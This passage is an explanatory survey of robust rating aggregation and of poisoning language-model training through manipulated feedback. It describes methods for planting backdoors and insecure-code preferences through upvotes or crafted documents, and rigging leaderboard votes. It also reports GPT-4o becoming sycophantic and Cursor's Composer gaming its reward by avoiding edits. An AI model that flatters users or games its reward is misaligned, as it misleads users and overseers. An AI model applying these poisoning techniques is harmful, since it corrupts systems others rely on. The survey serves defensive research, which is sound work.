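
Strategyproofness offers limited protection because it concerns the score a rater wants the film to get, rather than what the rater thought of it. A paid reviewer wants the film to score 10, so a report of 10 counts as truthful even if the reviewer hated the film. The breakdown point matters more for paid reviewers.

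When people vote on several quantities at once, the natural extension of the median is the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to everyone's votes. El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2021), in *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median*, compare it to the balance point of a tug of war in which everyone pulls with the same force, regardless of distance. No minority can move it arbitrarily far. But it isn't strategyproof, and the paper proves that there is no general limit on how much closer, in relative terms, a voter can bring it to their goal by lying.

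Suppose a town votes on taxes and parks. People disagree widely about taxes and nearly agree about parks, so one extra voter can move the result by up to 1 unit on taxes and by almost nothing on parks. This voter wants taxes 0.9 higher and parks funding 0.1 higher. If they vote honestly, part of their vote's pull goes toward parks, where it has almost no effect, and taxes rise by only 0.78. The result is then 0.16 from their goal. If they pretend to agree with everyone else about parks, taxes rise by the full 0.9 and the result is 0.10 away. El-Mhamdi and colleagues warn of a vicious cycle in which everyone votes this way and only the most divisive issue is left.

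A voter can gain a lot by lying only if their goal is in a precise position, so El-Mhamdi and colleagues think strong incentives to lie are unlikely in practice. They also prove a limit on this gain for large electorates whose votes are drawn independently from a smooth distribution. The result is harder to pull in some directions than in others. Let Λ be the ratio of its greatest resistance to its least. An honest vote leaves the voter at most (1 + Λ)/(2√Λ) times as far from their goal as the best lie would. This factor is 1.25 when Λ is 4 and about 5 when Λ is 100.

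A town could instead take the median of each quantity separately. No individual can then gain by lying, though groups still can. But the separate medians may not make sense together. If three people each want to spend the whole budget on a different project, the median for every project is zero. The geometric median gives each project a third of the budget.

### Items with few ratings

A hundred fake accounts on a site with 10,000 honest users are about 1% of the total. If they all rate a film that only 20 honest people have rated, they make up 83% of its raters and can set its median rating. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) point out in *Robust Sparse Voting* that some items on large platforms have no honest ratings at all, so one account can set the score.

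Their remedy is to cap each person's effect. A rule has what they call L-Lipschitz resilience if removing one person's ratings never changes any item's score by more than L. F attackers can therefore move a score by at most F × L, even when they outnumber everyone else. Neither the mean nor the median has this property.

Allouah and colleagues achieve it by adding a penalty for leaving a default score, z₀. The item's score is the z that minimises

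(z − z₀)²/(2L) + Σ |z − rating|,

where the sum runs over the item's ratings. Every rater pulls the score towards their own rating with equal force, and the penalty acts like a spring that pulls it back to the default. The next table uses a default of 5 and L = 0.5.

| Ratings | Median | Capped score |
|---|---|---|
| One fake 10 | 10 | 5.5 |
| Three fake 10s | 10 | 6.5 |
| Two honest 7s | 7 | 6 |
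| Nine honest 7s, two fake 0s | 7 | 7 |
| Nine honest 7s, twelve fake 0s | 0 | 3.5 |

In the third row, two honest people agree on 7, but the film gets a 6 because the rule can't distinguish them from two attackers. A lower L gives more protection, but it then takes more honest raters to move a score away from the default.

People also use rating scales differently, and an item's few raters may all happen to be harsh. Allouah and colleagues' full algorithm, Mehestan, first estimates a common scale by comparing people who rated the same items. It caps each person's effect on these estimates too, since attackers could otherwise distort other people's ratings. If all raters agree on the merits of the items and differ only in scale, and any two of them have scored some pair of items differently, Mehestan provably recovers the shared ranking once every item has more than

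(8/L) × (range of true scores / smallest gap between them)²

ratings. With L = 0.1 and a range ten times the smallest gap, this comes to 8,000 ratings per item, which few items on any site receive.

Mehestan needed far less data in simulations with 150 honest voters and 300 items. Setting L to 0.1 reduced accuracy only slightly when everyone was honest, and it helped considerably when some voters were malicious. But the malicious voters all submitted the same random scores, which is a weak attack. With very few ratings per item, a simpler median-based method did better.

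Capping each account's influence is not enough if attackers can open accounts freely. Tournesol, a site where volunteers compare YouTube videos to decide which deserve wider recommendation, therefore also limits the combined influence of unknown accounts. *Solidago* (Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues, 2022) describes the system, which has run the site since September 2023. Users with an email address from an organisation that doesn't hand them out freely start with full trust, and they can vouch for others. A fully trusted user who vouches for fake accounts can add at most four people's worth of trust in total, however many fake accounts there are and however they vouch for each other.

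Accounts without trust still have some voting power, but on each video it totals at most 2 votes plus 10% of the trusted votes. If 30 trusted people have rated a video, a thousand fake accounts share 5 votes, or 0.005 each. This protects against Sybils much better than the cap alone, although a video that no trusted person has rated is still open to a small attack.

Bonnet-Weill and colleagues extend capped medians to cases where each source submits a whole probability distribution, such as a forecast with its uncertainty. They prove that one corrupted input can move the standard average of distributions (the Wasserstein barycentre) arbitrarily far. Their regularised versions limit the influence of any set of inputs according to the set's weight.

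### Voting among random subsets of users

A recommender system does more than average scores, and its response to fake ratings can be hard to analyse. *PORE* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2023) avoids this analysis by training many copies of the system, each on a small random subset of users, and recommending the items that most copies choose. If there are few fake accounts, most copies are trained without any. The method works with any recommender, no matter how many items each fake account rates.

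On MovieLens-1M, a set of about a million film ratings by 6,040 users, each copy trained on 500 users by default. About 8% of such subsets would include a given fake account, and 58% would include at least one of ten fake accounts. Jia and colleagues use the votes to calculate how many of a user's top recommendations are certain to survive any attack with a given number of fake accounts.

The method loses little accuracy when nobody attacks. With subsets of 1,000 users, 26% of its top ten recommendations were films the user had rated in the held-out data, compared with 27% for the same recommender trained on everyone. But it requires a lot of computing. The main experiments trained 100,000 copies of the recommender.

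The guarantee can vanish when a large share of accounts is fake. It also protects against vandalism better than against fraud, because even if seven of ten recommendations are safe, an attacker may still control the other three, and a dishonest seller needs only one. Jia and colleagues leave such targeted attacks to future work. Their calculation also starts from clean ratings, so a site whose data already contain fake ratings can't use it to measure the damage.

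### When most raters are dishonest

If 50 people rate a film about 7 and another 50 rate it about 2, either group could be the honest one. The data look the same in both cases, so no rule that returns a single score can be reliably right. Christiano's algorithms avoid this problem by giving different users different recommendations, but some tasks need one answer for everybody.

*Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) lets the learner return a short list of answers and requires only one of them to be close to the truth. This is called list-decodable learning, an idea from earlier work on clustering. An attacker who controls 90% of the data can create nine fake groups that look as plausible as the honest one, so the list needs about ten answers. It doesn't need many more, because the data can contain only ten separate groups of that size.

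Finding the groups is hard when each data point has hundreds of dimensions. Charikar and colleagues' algorithm gives every point its own estimate and forces all the estimates into a small ellipsoid, a stretched sphere. Points can influence each other only through the ellipsoid's shape. The algorithm removes fake points that change the shape a lot, because they stand out as outliers, and those that change it only slightly do little harm. The algorithm then groups the estimates into clusters, repeats the process within each cluster, and returns one answer per cluster.

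When the aim is to estimate a mean, the best answer on the list has an error of order

σ√(log(2/(1 − β))/(1 − β)),

where β is the dishonest share and σ limits the spread of the honest data in any direction. With 90% of the data fake, this is about 5.5σ, leaving out constants. That would be useless for a single film score. But in 1,000 dimensions, a typical honest point can itself be about 32σ from the mean, so an error of 5.5σ is a big improvement on picking an honest point at random. If at least 51% of the data are honest, one answer is enough.

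The learner can then pick the right answer from the list using a few verified data points, which someone has checked carefully. The number needed grows with the logarithm of the list's length, so a list of 100 needs only about twice as many as a list of ten. Conversely, if a method works with two verified points, a learner without any can run it on random pairs from the untrusted data, and each pair gives one candidate answer. With 10% honest data, about one pair in 100 is entirely honest, so a few hundred pairs will almost certainly include a good one.

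"Honest" can again mean any group of interest. *A Data Prism* (2017) suggests using such methods to extract information about one demographic group from a large mixed dataset. In their main applications, however, Charikar and colleagues treat the group's data as independent draws from one distribution, an assumption that Christiano doesn't need.

For years, the best answer on these lists had an error that grew with the dishonest share β and that more data couldn't reduce. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (Chen, Compton and colleagues, 2025) proved that a longer list can make the error as small as desired when the honest data follow a standard bell curve in every dimension. A list of length exp(O(log²(1/(1 − β))/ε²)) is enough for an error of ε, and the paper shows that no method can achieve this with a much shorter list.

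The table gives rough figures for 75% fake data in 1,000 dimensions, leaving out constants. The error is in standard deviations. The last column gives the number of verified points needed for the same accuracy without any untrusted data.

| Error | Length of list | Verified points to choose from it | Verified points alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 2,200 | 31 | 4,000 |
| 0.1 | 10⁸³ | 19,000 | 100,000 |

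Data that are three-quarters fake can still greatly reduce the amount of checking. But the result in the last row is not achievable in practice, because the running time of Chen and colleagues' algorithm grows as a power of the number of dimensions, and the exponent is proportional to the logarithm of the list's length. The list in that row has about 192 entries.

### How much a trusted manager has to check

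Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016), in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, apply the same idea to ratings. A manager wants to find the best items in a large collection. Most of the raters may be dishonest and working together, but the manager can also rate some items personally. Let τ be the share of items the manager wants to keep and ε the acceptable loss in their average quality, on a scale from 0 to 1. The manager then has to rate a number of items of order

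log(1/((1 − β)τε))/(τε²).

Finding the top 10% with an average loss of 0.1 when 75% of raters are dishonest takes about 6,000 items, leaving out constants. This number is the same for ten thousand raters as for ten million. Without the logarithm it would be 1,000, and Steinhardt and colleagues show that in some cases no method can succeed with substantially fewer than 1,000.

The size of the crowd doesn't matter because the manager never has to judge individual raters. Reliable raters roughly agree on which items are best, so they form one large cluster, and at most four separate clusters can each contain a quarter of the raters. The manager only has to rate a random sample of items and find the cluster that matches those ratings. Similarly, the sample an opinion poll needs for a given accuracy hardly depends on the size of the population.

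Two raters may have no items in common, so the algorithm can't compare them directly. Instead, it fills in each rater's missing opinions by looking for a simple pattern in the whole table of ratings. It also makes every rater choose the same number of top items, because otherwise a spammer who praised half of all items would have more influence than an honest rater who praised the best 10%. Finally, it averages the lists of the raters who best match the manager and selects items from the result.

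When most raters are dishonest, the manager needs to rate some items too, because attackers can copy the honest raters' behaviour exactly while swapping the items around. The manager should do this after everyone else has finished, because attackers who knew which items the manager would check could rate those honestly and lie about the rest.

The manager's workload is reasonable, but in the example the theorem requires about 6.4 million ratings from each rater, because the number grows with 1/(τ(1 − β)³ε⁴). Steinhardt and colleagues say this is probably not optimal, and the formula they hope for would give about 1,400. As it stands, the theorem shows that limited checking can be enough in principle, but it doesn't offer a practical way to run a review site.

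Christiano's algorithms need no manager because each honest user's own reports serve as the check, as the target's ratings do in the Influence Limiter. But every honest user has to receive some bad recommendations, whereas a manager's checks benefit everyone at once. Steinhardt and colleagues draw a similar contrast, noting that Christiano's users learn an item's quality as part of the task and that his algorithms don't have to produce one overall list of good items.

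A single list also has to reflect somebody's taste. If a vegetarian manages the restaurant site from earlier, the algorithm treats the vegetarians as the reliable raters, and the steak lovers get a list of vegetarian restaurants. Honest-user regret protects both groups, but it doesn't determine which restaurants the site should put on its front page.

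## What manipulated feedback does to language models

Review sites use ratings to score films or sellers, but developers who train a language model on ratings use them to change the model itself. Each rating slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine how likely it is to give any particular answer. A false rating can therefore change the model's answers to questions that received no ratings.

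### How a vote enters training

The older method uses a reward model, whose scores determine the predicted chance of someone preferring answer A to answer B:

σ(score of A − score of B), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

If answer A scores 1 point higher than answer B, A should win 73% of comparisons between them, and a 3-point lead means 95%. Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this process for ChatGPT, in which OpenAI combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it, and has to decide how much each one counts.

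Two newer methods train the language model on votes directly. Both use the quantity

s = log(probability of the answer now / probability before training).

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) takes pairs of answers and minimises

−log σ(β × (s of the preferred answer − s of the rejected answer)).

KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization) needs only a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single answer. It raises s for answers with a thumbs-up and lowers it for answers with a thumbs-down, relative to how far the model as a whole has moved from its original behaviour. In both methods, a larger β keeps the model closer to that behaviour.

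With β = 0.1, doubling the preferred answer's probability and halving the other's reduces the DPO loss only from 0.69 to 0.63. Training therefore keeps pushing in the same direction, and unanimous votes can change the model a lot. None of these formulas depends on who voted.

Coding tools can learn from what users do, without asking for votes. Cursor, a code editor, suggests code that the programmer can accept by pressing a key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) gives a simplified example in which the reward is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for no suggestion. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion earns p − 0.25 on average, so the model learns to make only suggestions with at least a 25% chance of being accepted.

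If fake accounts send 10% of the reactions and accept every suggestion, the model breaks even when real users accept about 17% of the time, so real users see more bad suggestions. Cursor's model handles over 400 million requests a day, so a tenth of all reactions would be hard to fake. But an attacker who cared about only one obscure programming library would need far fewer fake reactions.

Cursor also retrains Composer, its coding agent, on users' reactions. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor can release a new version as often as every five hours. This schedule is much closer to the round-by-round learning in Christiano's theory than updating a model every few months would be. Before releasing each version, Cursor runs tests that should catch general damage but could easily miss a narrow attack.

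Other companies reserve the right to train on ordinary users' feedback. GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) covers individual users of Copilot, its coding assistant. From 24 April 2026, GitHub may train on the suggestions they accept and on their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings unless they opt out. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, rating an answer can put the whole conversation into the training data, even if the user has opted out of training. Neither policy specifies how much weight ratings get in training.

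Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* explains that the company keeps rated conversations for up to five years and may train on them, after removing the link to the user's ID. This protects privacy, but unless a company keeps a substitute, such as a random number for each account, it can't tell afterwards which votes came from the same person. Most of the methods described so far require this information.

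### An attacker who can only vote

In 2023, Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr poisoned the preference comparisons used to train a reward model, so that a secret phrase made the language model comply with harmful requests. Early attacks like this usually assume that the attacker controls both the prompt and the answer, but an ordinary chatbot user only writes the prompt and votes on the response.

In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested how much damage a user can do by manipulating feedback. Their attacker asks the model to choose at random between a normal answer and a false or harmful one, then upvotes the bad answer when it appears.

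The randomness matters because users can only upvote the bad answer if it appears, and its probability must have room to rise. In a simple model with two possible answers, the average change from upvoting one of them is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is its current probability. This is 0.25 when p is 50%, but only about 0.01 when p is 1%. GPT-5, a much stronger model than those in the training experiments, gave the bad answer 43% of the time when asked to choose in this way.

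In their main experiments, Hillel and colleagues used KTO to train Zephyr-7B-beta, a small open model, on 2,000 rated answers. Of these, 200 were poisoned, and the rest came from a public dataset of ordinary preferences. The attacker tried to plant three things: an invented animal, false financial news such as a stock market crash, and insecure code that doesn't check a website's security certificate. The researchers then tested the model without the attacker's instructions, by offering it two options and by asking open-ended questions.

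| Planted content | Chosen when the model had two options | Appeared in open-ended answers |
|---|---|---|
| Invented animal | 51%, or 65% if the attacker's prompts included the test question | No clear effect |
| False financial news | 81% | No clear effect |
| Insecure code | 53% | 60% |

Before the attack, the model chose the invented animal 5% of the time and the false news 34% of the time. Its general ability hardly changed. After the attack with the invented animal, its score on a short general-knowledge exam fell from 63% to about 60%. A developer who looked only at such scores would probably not notice the attack.

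A model that guessed between two options would score 50%, so the basic attack left the model roughly undecided about whether the invented animal exists. The two-option test also resembles the attack, since in both, the model chooses between two statements. This may partly explain why the false facts didn't carry over to open-ended answers, where even 5,000 examples, 40% of them poisoned, had no clear effect. But with 10,000 examples, half of them poisoned, false content appeared in 16% of open-ended answers.

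Insecure code is the most worrying result, because programmers usually ask for code in open-ended requests. Hillel and colleagues suggest that making a model favour something it can already do is easier than teaching it a new fact that contradicts what it has already learned.

For an attacker who writes the training examples directly, the same paper reports much higher figures of 97% with two options and 93% for open-ended questions. That attacker also poisoned 10% of the data, or 200 of the 2,000 examples. Reaching 93% with 200 written examples, compared with 16% with 5,000 votes, suggests that controlling the text is far more effective than controlling the votes.

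The attack was also weaker under DPO, at 11% for two options and 5% for open-ended questions. Hillel and colleagues call these effects comparable to KTO's, which seems to overstate the similarity. They simulated all the feedback, and they note that commercial systems may have safeguards they couldn't test. Their results are good evidence that votes alone can change what a model does, but don't show how easily someone could do this to a large commercial chatbot.

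### Numbers and shares

Adding ordinary feedback did little to weaken the attack. When Hillel and colleagues mixed 100 poisoned examples about financial news with 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false news 73% of the time. They suggest this is because the poisoned examples all push the model in one direction, while the ordinary ones are mostly about other things and so don't counteract them. Fake accounts have the same advantage when they rate a film that few honest people have rated.

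Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found a similar pattern in pretraining, the first stage of training, when a model learns from huge amounts of text. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, adding documents to the training text in which gibberish followed a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 such documents, but with 250, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the phrase and normal text otherwise.

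The largest model read over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of its training text, compared with 0.0035% for the smallest model. They worked about equally well on both. The pattern also held in fine-tuning, where the attacker wanted a trigger phrase to make the model comply with harmful requests. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack's success.

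In these experiments the attacker writes the documents, and the trigger phrase is so rare that clean text never contradicts what the model learns about it. The results don't show that 250 votes can corrupt a chatbot, because on a common question honest users vote too. Suppose 10,000 honest people prefer one answer and 250 fake accounts prefer another. A reward model fitted to these votes alone would still score the honest choice higher by ln(10,000/250), or about 3.7. Another 10,000 fake votes would eliminate that lead.

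An attacker's share of the votes therefore still matters on questions that many people rate, much as in the two-seller example. On questions that hardly anyone else rates, the number of poisoned examples matters more. An attacker can choose one of these obscure questions, so a large dataset gives little protection if most of its feedback is on other subjects.

Souly and colleagues also didn't show that their backdoors would survive the later stages of training, and found that further training on clean data could weaken the backdoors. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) studies a more realistic route, in which the attacker posts comments on public web pages. It estimates that about 0.13% of attempts would end up in the training data, so placing 250 documents would take roughly 190,000 attempts, which is feasible with automated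 tools.

Planted comments made models prefer one company to another, but later training on clean instructions removed much of this bias. A model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect, and one with 709 million kept less than 15%. These models are tiny by current standards, so it is hard to know whether the trend continues in larger ones.

### Rigged votes on leaderboards

Votes also determine how language models rank on public leaderboards, and developers advertise high rankings. The best-known leaderboard is LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, where users compare two anonymous answers to their prompt and vote for the better one. By May 2025, LMArena had collected over 3 million votes on more than 400 models, or about 15,000 votes per model, since each vote compares two models. It calculates ratings with the same formula as a reward model, but scores each language model instead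 of each answer.

To rig the ranking, an attacker has to recognise which model wrote an anonymous answer. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) reports that a simple classifier based on word counts can identify a chosen model more than 95% of the time if the attacker picks suitable prompts. The paper then simulates attacks using 1.7 million real past votes.

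| Change in rank | Rigged votes | Prompts the attacker has to send |
|---|---|---|
| From 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| From 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

The attacker needs so many prompts because the site picks the models, and the target seldom appears. Without defences, the attack would cost about $440, mostly for building the classifier. If the site ignored votes on reused prompts, the attacker would need a new prompt and classifier each time, at about $2.20 each. Moving from fifth place to first would then cost about $450,000.

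*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) showed that an attacker can raise a model's rating even by voting in comparisons that don't include it. A model's rating depends on how strong its past opponents appear to be, so a vote for an opponent it has often beaten can raise its own rating. In simulations, an attacker who used every comparison this way could improve a model's rank with a few hundred rigged votes.

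Recognising models has become easier as well. In *InterPol*, Cho and Kim (2026) trained a language model to recognise one target model's answers. Raising the target's rank then took about 19% fewer prompts than with earlier methods. Voting against the target's competitors as well as for the target took about 70% fewer prompts than voting only for the target. These simulations may overstate the work needed to attack a leading model, because most assume that every model is equally likely to appear. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* confirms that the company shows the best models more often.

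Chatbot Arena's developers worked with the researchers on the first of these studies, and said in January 2025 that they knew of no attempts to rig the rankings. They already used bot detection and limits on voting, and were adding logins and further checks. Their statement is only weak evidence that nobody had tried, because the same study found that an attacker could easily avoid one kind of detection by voting in line with the public rankings whenever the target model didn't appear.

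A developer can also gain votes without faking any. Meta submitted a version of Llama 4 that ranked second on LMArena, but the public version lacked the expressive, emoji-filled style that voters had seen. According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, LMArena revealed that Meta had tuned the submitted version to appeal to human voters. The votes were presumably honest, but they were for a different model from the one Meta released.

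### Honest votes that misled training

None of these studies reports a deliberate attack on a deployed language model through feedback, and neither do OpenAI's and Cursor's accounts of training on live feedback. A narrow attack could be hard to notice, so some may have happened undetected. Even without an attacker, feedback from ordinary users has contributed to at least one serious failure.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a widely used model in ChatGPT. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

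Among other changes, the update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that users' votes probably made the problem worse, because people sometimes favour agreeable answers. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

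OpenAI's tests did not detect the problem. The new version did well in a trial before release, which the company judged partly by users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. But the new reward signal used the same kind of clicks, so the trial was a poor way to detect that the model had learned to seek approval too much. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway, which it later called the wrong decision.

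Someone who clicks thumbs-up because they enjoyed a flattering answer is being honest. The vote accurately reflects how the answer felt at the time, but not whether it was good for them. Identifying dishonest users wouldn't solve this problem, because every user could be honest. A learner could have zero honest-user regret, as measured by these votes, and still learn to flatter users.

Cursor has had similar problems with its reward signals. Jackson and colleagues describe how Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. The engineers noticed that it was making fewer edits and changed the reward. Frequent updates let them correct the mistake quickly, but a team has to be watching the right measure to notice such a problem.

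Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, thinks that using thumbs-up data at all is risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong. OpenAI still considers the votes useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something was wrong with the answer. After withdrawing the update, it started adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also committed to blocking releases over problems with a model's behaviour, even when trial users like the new version.

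## Defending preference training, and how far the guarantees carry over

Several defences for preference training assume that an attacker can change only a limited number of votes. These methods ignore who sent each vote, so a developer can use them on anonymous data.

### Limiting the damage from flipped votes

In a duelling bandit, the learner picks two options and sees only which one wins, as when a chatbot shows two answers and asks for a vote. *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback* (Di, He and Gu, 2024) considers an attacker who sees each pair of answers and the honest vote before deciding whether to flip it. The attacker can flip at most C votes in total, a corruption budget like those described earlier. Each answer's score is a weighted sum of D known features, such as length or politeness, and the learner has to find the weights.

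The algorithm gives a vote less weight when there have been few earlier votes on similar comparisons. A single vote on an unusual pair of answers could otherwise move the estimates a long way, so an attacker would target those pairs. Leaving out logarithms,

regret ≤ O((D√T + DC)/κ),

where κ is the smallest slope of the curve that converts a gap between scores into a chance of winning. Di and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do substantially better in the worst case.

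With ten features and a million votes, D√T is 10,000, so an attacker who flips 1,000 votes doubles the bound. If the attacker flips a tenth of the votes, the bound exceeds the largest possible regret, so it provides no guarantee.

Dividing by κ can make the bound much worse. With the usual curve, 1/κ is about 10 if scores differ by at most 2 points, but about 400 if they can differ by 6. When one answer nearly always wins, it is hard to tell from the votes how much better it is. A refined algorithm by Di and colleagues removes κ from the √T term but not from the term for flipped votes.

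The developer also has to guess C in advance. A guess of √T, or 1,000 for a million votes, does little harm if nobody attacks, but the guarantee no longer holds if an attacker flips more votes than that. *Robust Linear Dueling Bandits with Post-serving Context under Unknown Delays* (2026) studies a version in which votes can also arrive late and an attacker may choose the delays.

Developers often train on a fixed batch of votes instead of choosing each comparison in turn. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2024) covers this case and assumes that an attacker can alter a share p of the comparisons, including the answers being compared. Its method fits a reward model, drops the share p of votes that the model predicts worst, and refits the model to the rest. It repeats these steps until the fit stops improving. The versions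 that need less complete data then consider all the reward models that fit almost as well and train for the least favourable of them.

The remaining harm depends on what the honest comparisons cover. If they are informative about every feature, the error is nearly proportional to p, the fraction of comparisons that are corrupted. Under weaker conditions, it grows like √p or p^(1/4). When p is 1%, these three rates are 0.01, 0.1 and 0.32, before multiplying by factors that can be large.

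The best rate requires a lot of data on every topic. If feature vectors have length at most 1, the conditions for that rate fail for any topic with fewer comparisons than the attacker can corrupt. The guarantee therefore does not cover an attacker who targets an obscure question. Mandal and colleagues ran only preliminary simulations in a grid world, a simple navigation task, and left tests on language models to future work.

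*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) presents a defence for DPO. In the simple models it analyses, flipping a vote changes the direction of training by an amount that depends only on how different the two answers are. The developer can therefore calculate before training which flips would do the most damage. If an attacker can flip at most K votes, the method deletes the K comparisons with the largest potential effect, whether or not their votes were flipped.

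The experiments used 160,000 comparisons from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, with 30% of the votes flipped. Error was measured as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the resulting model and one trained on clean votes. When the attacker flipped the comparisons with the largest effects, deletion reduced the divergence from 0.155 to 0.018. This is the method's easiest case, because those are the comparisons it deletes. Against an attack aimed at a particular target model, the best version's divergence was only 9% lower than that of DPO with the same penalty for moving away from the starting model.

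Deleting the comparisons whose answers differ most also removes useful information, and Yang and colleagues found that this loss can outweigh the protection when attacks are smaller. The guarantee no longer applies if the developer underestimates K. Their main experiments used a simple model with 384 fixed features, and they describe their tests on small nonlinear models as preliminary.

*Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) penalises overconfidence, which makes DPO more robust to noisy votes. Random noise is easier to handle than an attack, because random errors partly cancel out, while an attacker's false votes all push in the same direction.

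### Judging labellers by their record

A developer who knows which votes came from the same person can give more weight to people with good records. Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, ask each labeller for the probability that one answer is better than the other. Once the system learns which answer was in fact better, it multiplies the labeller's weight by

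1 − α × (average squared error).

This is multiplicative weights with labellers as the experts. With 100 labellers and 100 rounds, the recommended α is about 0.2. After those rounds, a labeller with an average squared error of 0.09 has 28 times the weight of one who always says 50%. Regret against the best labeller is of order √T, whereas a simple average can have regret proportional to T.

Hao and Duan prove that labellers maximise their expected total weight by reporting honestly, because squared error rewards honest probabilities. In their model, using the median doesn't encourage honesty, because labellers want the system to use their own report and so report whatever they expect the median to be.

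The method has the same weakness as the schemes for selfish experts described earlier, because a labeller who wants to plant a particular falsehood may be willing to accept a lower weight. The method also requires the right answer after every round. Hao and Duan expect this to come from customers' experience with the model, so the company would have to trust its customers' feedback instead of the labellers'. Their simulations used randomly generated opinions and right answers.

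Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, judge users without knowing the right answers. Their system shows each user one answer from a strong model and one from a weaker model. Someone who reads both carefully should usually prefer the strong model's answer, while someone who clicks at random will choose it half the time. If careful users choose it with probability μ, a user with attentiveness η chooses it with probability

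½ + η(μ − ½).

The system estimates η for every user and discards the votes of the least attentive.

Cai and Li tested this by training Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on votes from 400 simulated users who each made 50 comparisons. A reward model supplied the careful judgments. The table shows how often the trained model's answers beat the original model's.

| Source of prompts | Simulated users | All votes | Most attentive 80% of users |
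|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 80% careful, 20% careless | 63% | 67% |
| UltraFeedback | Attentiveness varies smoothly | 58% | 64% |
| HelpSteer3 | 80% careful, 20% careless | 67% | 73% |
| HelpSteer3 | Attentiveness varies smoothly | 67% | 68% |

This is evidence that filtering by user can improve a real language model. But filtering made no difference when both answers came from the same model, because nothing separated careful users from careless ones.

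The simulated users were careless, not malicious. Suppose careful users choose the strong model's answer 98% of the time, and an attacker votes honestly on 45 comparisons and falsely on five. The attacker's estimated attentiveness is about 0.8, which is above the average of 0.75 in the smoothly varying population, so the filter would probably keep all five false votes.

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimates annotators' reliability and the right answers together, then gives less weight to comparisons on which reliable annotators disagree. This should help with careless mistakes. But disagreement may reflect real differences in taste, and a group of attackers could appear reliable by agreeing with each other.

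### The price of truthful voting

Even labellers who care about the model can have a reason to lie. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example, which we can describe using an answer's brevity and detail. One labeller cares only about brevity and the other only about detail. Answer A scores ½ on both, while answer B scores ¾ on brevity and 0 on detail.

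If both labellers are honest, A has a total value of 1 and B has ¾, so the system chooses A. If the first labeller instead pretends to dislike detail as much as they like brevity, A's apparent total falls to ½ and the system chooses B. The first labeller's benefit rises from ½ to ¾, while the second's falls from ½ to 0.

In larger examples, a single strategic labeller can make the result almost arbitrarily bad under an existing method that maximises total reported benefit. Labellers can exaggerate their preferences even if they only choose between answers. Someone with a slight preference would honestly choose the preferred answer perhaps 60% of the time, but can make the preference look strong by choosing it every time.

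Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that any method that completely prevents such lies (a "strategyproof" method) achieves, in the worst case, at most 1/N of the best possible average benefit, where N is the number of labellers. For 100 labellers, that is 1%. Their proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which implies that a strategyproof voting rule either always follows one particular voter or only chooses between two fixed options. Following one voter can be terrible for everyone else, and both fixed options may be bad.

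This is a worst case, and people who rate chatbots probably agree about many things. But it shows that no voting rule can guarantee both honesty and good results for every possible set of preferences.

Their own method accepts a small incentive to lie. It estimates each labeller's preferences separately, takes the median weight for each feature, and chooses the behaviour that does best after allowing for uncertainty in the estimates. If each labeller makes k comparisons, the most anyone can gain by lying is of order √(D/k), and the loss in average benefit is of order

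√(D/N) + N√(D/k),

leaving out logarithms and factors for how well the data cover different behaviours. With ten features and 100 labellers, the first term is about 0.3. Getting the second term down to the same size takes a million comparisons from each labeller, which is far too many for people to make.

The method also assumes that the developer can adjust each feature independently. Brevity and detail violate this assumption, since a very short answer can't also be very detailed.

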